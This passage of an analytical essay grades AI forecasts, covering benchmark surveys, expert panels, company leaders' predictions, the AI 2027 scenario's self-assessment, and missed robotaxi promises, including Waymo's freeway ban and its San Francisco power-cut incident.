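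SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had capped scores near 80%, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 makes that explanation much more likely. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

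The 84% isn't a strict upper limit, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct answers. But the test is so faulty that a seven-point miss is almost no evidence of whether the forecasters expected too much of AI's coding ability.

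The other questions in the survey were about money, public opinion and the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents predicted whether each rating would rise.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
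| Will its rating for model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its persuasion rating rise from medium to high? | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

A model could earn a high rating for weapons risk either by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters doubted that models could help experts in this way, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their forecasts were wrong because they also didn't expect models to give real help to people with basic training, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

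The revenue miss matters more for the claim that technologists underestimate how long products take to arrive, because revenue comes from products that customers can already buy. The enthusiasts expected about half of the actual revenue of $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey question, which listed the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times in a year. Tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

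Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, about 86% or 87% of the ranges contained it, so they were slightly too wide. For revenue, only 58% did, so forecasters were too sure of themselves, and their forecasts were also too low. They overestimated public concern about AI.

### Forecasts overtaken early

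The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in mid-2025, and some of its forecasts have already failed. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, which was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

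GPT-5.2's score of 33% is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a commenter under the post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI systems had collectively solved. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast 14%, but with only 15 problems, a couple of them can make a forecast wrong.

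The panel's forecasts of time horizons showed the same pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the spring of 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this left more than seven months for the record to rise further.

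Todd, a panel member who thinks almost everyone except company leaders underestimated recent progress, gives two more examples. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

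Collecting cases like these before the deadline brings back the distortion towards early events. A forecast of 3.4 hours for December can be proved too low in June, but a forecast of 30 hours can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may also prove too high, but it is too early to count it as a miss.

Questions that have reached their deadline don't have this problem, and on one of them the forecast also seems to have been too low. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

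### Does beating a benchmark forecast mean AI progressed faster?

In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the older, slower trend. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts were too low. He also treated a rise in benchmark scores from 10% to 20% as a much larger step than a rise from 2% to 4%, but the two are equal when scores grow by a constant factor. Scores on such benchmarks seem stuck for years and then rise quickly.

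The number of beaten forecasts also overstates the evidence, because scores on the AI Digest's five benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a single underlying ability. Companies put special effort into some of these tests too. Several respondents expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies train their models to do well on it. A model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument, without the full reasoning the question was meant to require. RE-Bench tasks are neat and give quick, clear feedback, unlike real research in codebases with millions of lines.

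Companies training for tests doesn't fully explain the underestimates, because forecasters also underestimated progress on tasks that nobody can rehearse. The Olympiad's organisers write new problems every year, and forecasters were more wrong about it than about any of the three benchmarks in the tournament. The 2022 survey also underestimated progress on essays and open-ended questions, which weren't benchmarks.

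The largest forecasting error may be in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated it yet, and Todd warns that validation could take several years. If the proof is correct, AI solved the problem about 28 years before the median forecast.

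Forecasters also underestimated progress outside benchmarks in mathematics, language and programming, but not in everything that AI researchers try to build. The 2016 respondents gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well as a person by early 2022, but Levermore judged that machines still couldn't do this in 2023. An overall verdict on whether AI came sooner or later than expected therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers asked.

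Forecasters who do well on benchmark questions are not necessarily reliable about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not consistently favour either the higher or the lower risk estimates. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

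## How accurate are company leaders and scenario writers?

Unlike survey respondents, who answer the organisers' questions, company leaders and scenario writers choose their own subjects, dates and wording, which makes their records harder to collect fairly. Benjamin Todd compared company leaders with other groups over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception, as they expected slightly too much progress. Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

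"Slightly" is a generous word for a range that wide. If something promised in six months takes six, the pace multiplier is 1, and if it takes 18, the multiplier is 0.33. A customer waiting for the system is unlikely to call a threefold delay small. But a year's delay is much smaller than some of the errors in surveys, such as the median date of 2054 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Counting the error in years therefore makes company leaders look much better than dividing the promised wait by the actual one.

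### Two collections with opposite results

Todd has a personal stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He admits that his own forecasts were too slow. The period he chose also favours optimists, because AI progressed at its faster, post-2024 rate throughout. Someone who always expects rapid progress would look like a good forecaster in this period, but would have looked like a terrible one in the ten years after Simon's 1957 speech.

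The cases Todd describes in most detail concern coding, mathematics and revenue, where AI did very well. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now, so his result is mainly about capability and sales. The groups also weren't answering the same questions. Members of the LEAP panel gave estimates for a fixed list of questions, while company leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, often hedged with "may" or "probably", and someone has to decide which remarks count as forecasts.

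Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Taylor collects AI predictions every year and grades the ones that have come due. She judged ten of the 12 predictions about 2025 false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The other was her own guess that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle, which underestimated it. Taylor warns that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking short-range predictions. Few of the 12 predictions came from heads of large companies.

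The two collections also differ in how they treat predictions that come true late. In 2024 Aidan McLau, who is in Taylor's collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks this false. OpenAI has since announced a solution, about nine months after McLau's deadline. If the proof is valid, McLau was far closer than the AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey, but a list that marks predictions only as true or false doesn't show this. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

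### Amodei on code, Altman on agents and Musk on intelligence

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. Taylor marks the 90% claim "false in the relevant sense". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also concludes that the claim hadn't come true, though it calls the situation somewhat complicated. At Anthropic, AI probably wrote most of the code that engineers added to the company's software, and a larger share of their single-use scripts.

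Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's forecast. The company would probably have said so if the share had passed 90%. So even at Anthropic, where the forecast was most likely to come true, reaching 90% seems to have taken more than twice the six months he predicted. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast was much further off.

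Even if Amodei had been right about the percentage, programmers would not necessarily have been getting several times as much done, though listeners would probably have assumed so. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude was making them 20–40% faster, even though it was already writing much of their code. The share of lines measures how people and machines divide the typing, and Redwood Research points out that it has no clear relationship to useful output.

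In his January 2025 post *Reflections*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made his best-known forecast for the year, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could book a trip on a travel website. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that agents of this kind struggled to become widely used. Agents for programmers did far better. Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

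The first half of Altman's forecast therefore came true for programming, if paying for an AI agent counts as hiring it. The second half is harder to defend. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Later agents were better, and in an Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. But Anthropic is an AI company whose staff use the newest models all day, and Altman was talking about companies in general. He also said only that these changes "may" happen, so his forecast can't be entirely wrong.

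In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor grades this mostly false but adds that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". He had moved his date back by a year and become more confident, as he has done when forecasting driverless cars.

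The 2024 wording is so loose that a generous grader could have counted the forecast as true before Musk made it, since a chatbot could already discuss more subjects than any one person. The 2025 definition is far stricter, because the forecast would be false if any person were still better than AI at a single activity. Five weeks before the deadline for the 2025 version, Zvi described AI models as "remarkably bad" at writing in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*.

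### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every digital tool a person can use at work, and reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. The forecast is about capability, so it could be correct even if no customer had access to the system.

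Redwood Research turned the description into three abilities that a grader could check. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, take over virtually all the research work that people can do remotely at a given company in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. This test is lenient, because success at only one would keep the question open.

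Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast of powerful AI. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Amodei and his colleagues have also used weaker words such as "could", so Redwood Research assumed that they meant about 50%. Its own estimate was 6%. At 50%, Anthropic's Brier score on the question will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood Research's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. One miss at 50% wouldn't be very damaging to Anthropic. Redwood Research also wanted Anthropic to publish predictions for earlier dates, so that people could test the company's view before mid-2027.

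Redwood Research worked backwards from a March 2027 arrival to estimate what should happen first, which Anthropic hadn't done. AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. By December it would do virtually all of their work.

Estimates differ on whether Anthropic kept to this schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an internal survey from April 2026 in which Anthropic's staff estimated an average coding speed-up of four times, well ahead of the schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was only two times, which would put the company well behind. He took account of a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought that result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join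 a study that might stop them from using it.

Redwood Research's reasons for doubting Anthropic have held up less well than its test. Its main evidence was METR's measurements, from which it extrapolated that AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR recorded slightly more than three hours in May, over seven months earlier than Redwood expected. This doesn't show that its 6% estimate was wrong, because powerful AI requires much more than the ability to complete three-hour tasks.

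Amodei's fuller description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In November 2026 Zvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof holds up, AI has met the mathematical part of the description, but it still writes nowhere near well enough to meet the literary part. Anthropic's staff were also less confident than the company was in its official forecast. Zvi reported in *AI #191* that only 58% of them expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the figure should have been over 95%.

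### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced an internal goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and warned that OpenAI might totally fail to reach it. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

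On that definition the forecast was exactly on time, which is rare for an AI company. But OpenAI chose and defined the target, and judged whether it had met it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but a stricter judge who required several days of work without help would probably have said OpenAI missed the target. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could do reliably in its own research grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied.

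### What kind of forecast was AI 2027?

Scenario writers make far more detailed forecasts than company leaders do. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI nearly automates OpenBrain's coding in early 2027. It then speeds up research on its successors so much that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year.

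In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, explains why it kept its dates. When the work started, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do essentially all human work. By the time they published, his median had moved later, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median because the chance of a late arrival is spread over decades. Rewriting the story around 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of work.

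Readers could easily mistake the title for the group's central estimate. If the story's events come somewhat late, that is roughly what the group expected. The group also included many details it considered individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop, so measuring the scenario's speed is a better test than counting wrong details.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

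In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a pace multiplier for each quantity in the story, and the overall figure was about 0.65. The story's first nine months ran from April to December 2025. At a pace of 0.65, those nine months would take about 14 months (9 / 0.65 = 13.8), so the world would reach the story's December 2025 around June 2026. By the end of 2025, only about six months of the story had happened.

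In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes place over the course of 2027. The same calculation puts it between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
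| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The SWE-bench forecast was the least accurate. The best score was 72% when the group wrote the scenario, which forecast 85%, and models gained only 2.5 of those 13 points, about a fifth. Faulty questions in the benchmark make 85% very hard to reach, but that only partly explains such a small gain. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than forecast. The forecast was for it to reach $500 billion about two months after publication, but it took about six, or 0.33 times the forecast pace.

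Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast by a growing margin. In Todd's comparison for September 2026, Anthropic was earning about 70% more than the scenario's leading company. The scenario underestimated how much customers would pay, even though many people had considered it absurdly aggressive. The group therefore expected test scores to rise sooner than they did and sales to rise later.

The group found that METR's time horizon measurements at 80% success were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model. They were rising at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the group had originally shared, because that graph contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph would have expected faster progress than METR measured, even though the underlying model was nearly right.

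The group also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the story said, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was close to its original assumption for the start. A pace multiplier describes this badly because it makes a wrong starting point look like slow progress.

### Why the average could be 65% or 84%

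The overall figure depends heavily on how the AI Futures Project combined its 15 predictions. It averaged within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so counting them equally gives that subject nearly half the weight.

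An example with invented numbers shows how the averaging method changes the result. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power all had a pace of 1.0, and the other eight, divided among four categories, all had a pace of 0.55. The average over predictions would be (7 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76. The average over the five categories would be (1.0 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64. From the same evidence, nine planned months would take about 12 months using the first average and about 14 using the second.

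The group sensibly preferred the lower average because it wanted to learn how fast AI's abilities were improving, and computing power is only one cause of that. An investor in data centres might reasonably prefer the higher one. To its credit, the group published both figures and chose the one that made its scenario look worse.

The group was grading its own scenario, though, and its judgement that most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace is open to argument. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind. The group conceded that the real race was closer and put the lead at zero to two months, but a reader complained that it never named the leading company. The same reader gave a middling grade to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the scenario gave no specific frequency.

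### The grade changed twice more in 2026

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, partly because Lifland and colleagues had stopped counting the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. Excluding the SWE-bench miss would by itself raise the estimate, so the increase from 65% doesn't show how much progress had sped up.

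Two other predictions in the story were clearly behind schedule in August. The largest error was the prediction that the public would care more about AI. The survey the group had chosen showed no increase, although the group suspected it had picked the wrong survey. The story also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. An AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

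In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI is already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. That would put research speed-up ahead of the scenario's schedule, though in February it had been one of the scenario's worst results.

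The writers' own expectations have shifted back and forth even more than the grades. They moved their dates later during 2025. In the spring of 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the AI that replaces software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers moved up from about 2030 to 2027. As recently as August, he had thought his cautious 2030 date for superhuman coding was looking right.

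In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people have gone too far too fast. He puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI #194*, he argues that if 2027 passes quietly, the scenario's writers should lose only some of their credibility, though some people will say they have lost all of it. He thinks they should lose about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton at 99%. Zvi's argument is fair for the forecasts that gave probabilities, but it would be less fair for the November headline, which said that the "intelligence explosion" looked set to happen in 2027 after all.

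### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

People take *AI 2027* seriously partly because of an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote alone during a weekend workshop in 2021. It covers five years, so graders can now check nearly all of it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sorts the main claims, drawing on an interview in which Kokotajlo graded himself.

Most of Kokotajlo's technical claims held up. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he wrote that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and later become agents working in groups. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as right. He also expected chatbots to start talking about their feelings and companies to control what they said on the subject.

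Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He expected a great surge of AI propaganda, and now says there was some, but much less than he had feared. He also thought the internet would split into ideological blocks, each with its own technology, and that AI would shift people's political opinions, but neither happened as he described. Nardo finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027* and suggests that its writers predict well when they can extend a steady trend on a graph, which doesn't work for politics.

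Two of Kokotajlo's successful claims were commercial. He expected AI to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and he expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. His accuracy extended beyond AI capabilities to what companies would build and sell, but he was wrong about what their products would do to society. Similarly, Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the AI industry correctly predicted that AI would improve very quickly but hasn't shown that AI will transform the world.

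Nardo shares the forecasters' outlook and writes of "our track record". His lists also condense a long document. A claim such as "2026 is the age of the AI assistant" is easy to count as correct because it gives no number of users, while "the internet will split" was clearly wrong. Still, the training-run figure was precise, and the forecast looked five years ahead, which is a long time in AI.

### Inside knowledge and reasons to exaggerate

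Company leaders have a financial reason to give early dates, because such forecasts help them raise money and hire staff. A reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* called company heads "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines and asked why anyone would trust them more than cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency. The sums involved have grown since then, and Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was listing its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, before its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 came due.

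The same leaders also see models that nobody outside the company has used, which is an advantage when a few months matter. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) shows how quickly a forecast based on public evidence can go out of date. Its author published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. She studies AI progress for a living and had no obvious reason to play it down.

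These two influences are hard to separate. A leader who exaggerates and a leader who has seen the next model will both give earlier dates than a superforecaster, and if progress is fast, both will look better informed. Staff surveys help only a little, because employees may own shares too. A fairer check is to let outsiders examine the unreleased systems and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

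In November 2026, METR investigated AI progress at Anthropic and included the company's internal models in its estimate. The public models alone were consistent with progress having jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that this view became untenable once the internal models were included. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's investigation.

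On this question, Anthropic was closer to METR's estimate than the outsiders were, and its published figure was lower than METR's estimate of roughly twofold. This is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't inflating this number. It is weaker evidence about the company's other forecasts, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow progress down.

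## Why did driverless cars and household robots arrive later than promised?

The makers of driverless cars missed their dates by many years, while AI company leaders have recently missed theirs by months or about a year. The carmakers mostly promised a release, naming a year when the public would be able to ride. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

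Brooks grades strictly, and a more generous grader might have passed one or two of the promises. But some of the best-known ones missed by so much that they would fail under a lenient standard too.

| Promise | At the deadline | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume robotaxi in commercial service in 2021 | A small service in Miami with safety drivers | No robotaxi service |
| GM's Cruise, 2017: a commercial robotaxi service in 2019 | No public service | Closed |
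| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Hundreds of cars, mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco | About 3,900 cars and over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None | About 1,500 on the Texas register |

Waymo provides about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million it had in mind in 2018. The daily figure is based on a weekly one from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report and puts weekly rides in May 2024 at 50,000. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) counts 15 American cities with a Waymo service, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives CNN's count of 13 operating areas.

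The fleet figure is the number of cars covered by a recall in June. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

Waymo has been much better at keeping promises made only a year ahead. It said it would add two cities in 2025, and it did. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, then opened in all five and in five others. One short-range promise looks likely to fail. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Waymo's co-head, Tekedra Mawakana, as expecting a million trips a week by the end of 2026, about twice the latest figure. These short-range forecasts were much easier to make than the earlier ones, because by 2025 Waymo was predicting how fast it could expand a working service rather than when it would have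 one.

Musk's forecasts have been unreliable even a few months ahead. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he said the fleet would double, which meant growing from the original 30 cars to 60. He also wanted Tesla to open in six more cities by the end of 2025, including Phoenix and Miami, but it opened in none of them on time.

Tesla has moved faster since then. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports that the company removed the safety operators from its Austin cars in January 2026 and then started limited services in several other cities. According to the fan site Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register in November and Waymo had 1,321. But a registered car may not be carrying riders, and Waymo has driven much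 farther. Tesla had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, while Waymo had passed 270 million by the end of June.

Musk had earlier promised that Tesla owners' own cars would drive themselves. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that the company now plans to offer this in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones. Some owners paid for the feature years ago and have since learned that their cars' computers can't run it.

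Amazon-owned Zoox is a distant third. It charged its first fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, but its San Francisco rides were still free, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

### Rare situations

Ordinary driving turned out to be easier to automate than unusual situations on the road. Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself along a freeway in 1987, yet in November 2026 Waymo had no freeway service anywhere. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

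Waymo had already tried to fix its problems with construction zones. It stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and began returning to freeways at the end of July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other problems from the previous year, including cars entering flooded streets and passing school buses while children could be crossing.

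A large fleet often meets rare situations. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles about once in 83 years. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so its cars would have met it about 33 times. A few test cars could drive for years without meeting it, and a demonstration on a chosen route would almost certainly miss it.

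### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check out of caution when its service was new.

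According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started bringing some of them back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote workers rose far above their usual number, and the workers fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

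Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so people had to move cars after at most about 64. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The cars could do the driving, but there were too few staff to help them during a power cut. Requests for help normally come at scattered times, so a small team can support a large fleet. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once. A test of one car at one traffic light without power would not have revealed this problem, because a worker would have answered within seconds.

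Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Brooks thinks the confirmation check was a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before a large launch. In his view, Waymo is solving a staffing problem by removing a safety check. Waymo would reply that its cars had already handled thousands of dark signals correctly. The changes dealt only with power cuts, and on 4 July 2026, as crowds gathered for fireworks, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north of the city.

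### Proof of safety, and the end of Cruise

Even if a company's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, showing it takes a long time. Crashes on American roads kill slightly more than one person per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet's true rate were exactly one death per 100 million miles, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/100 million), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company's cars would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles.

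Injuries are much more common than deaths, so good evidence about them comes sooner. Waymo estimates that in 270 million miles of driving, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. This is a very large difference, even allowing for Waymo having done the analysis. But the result covers only five metropolitan areas and provides little evidence about road types the cars have hardly used.

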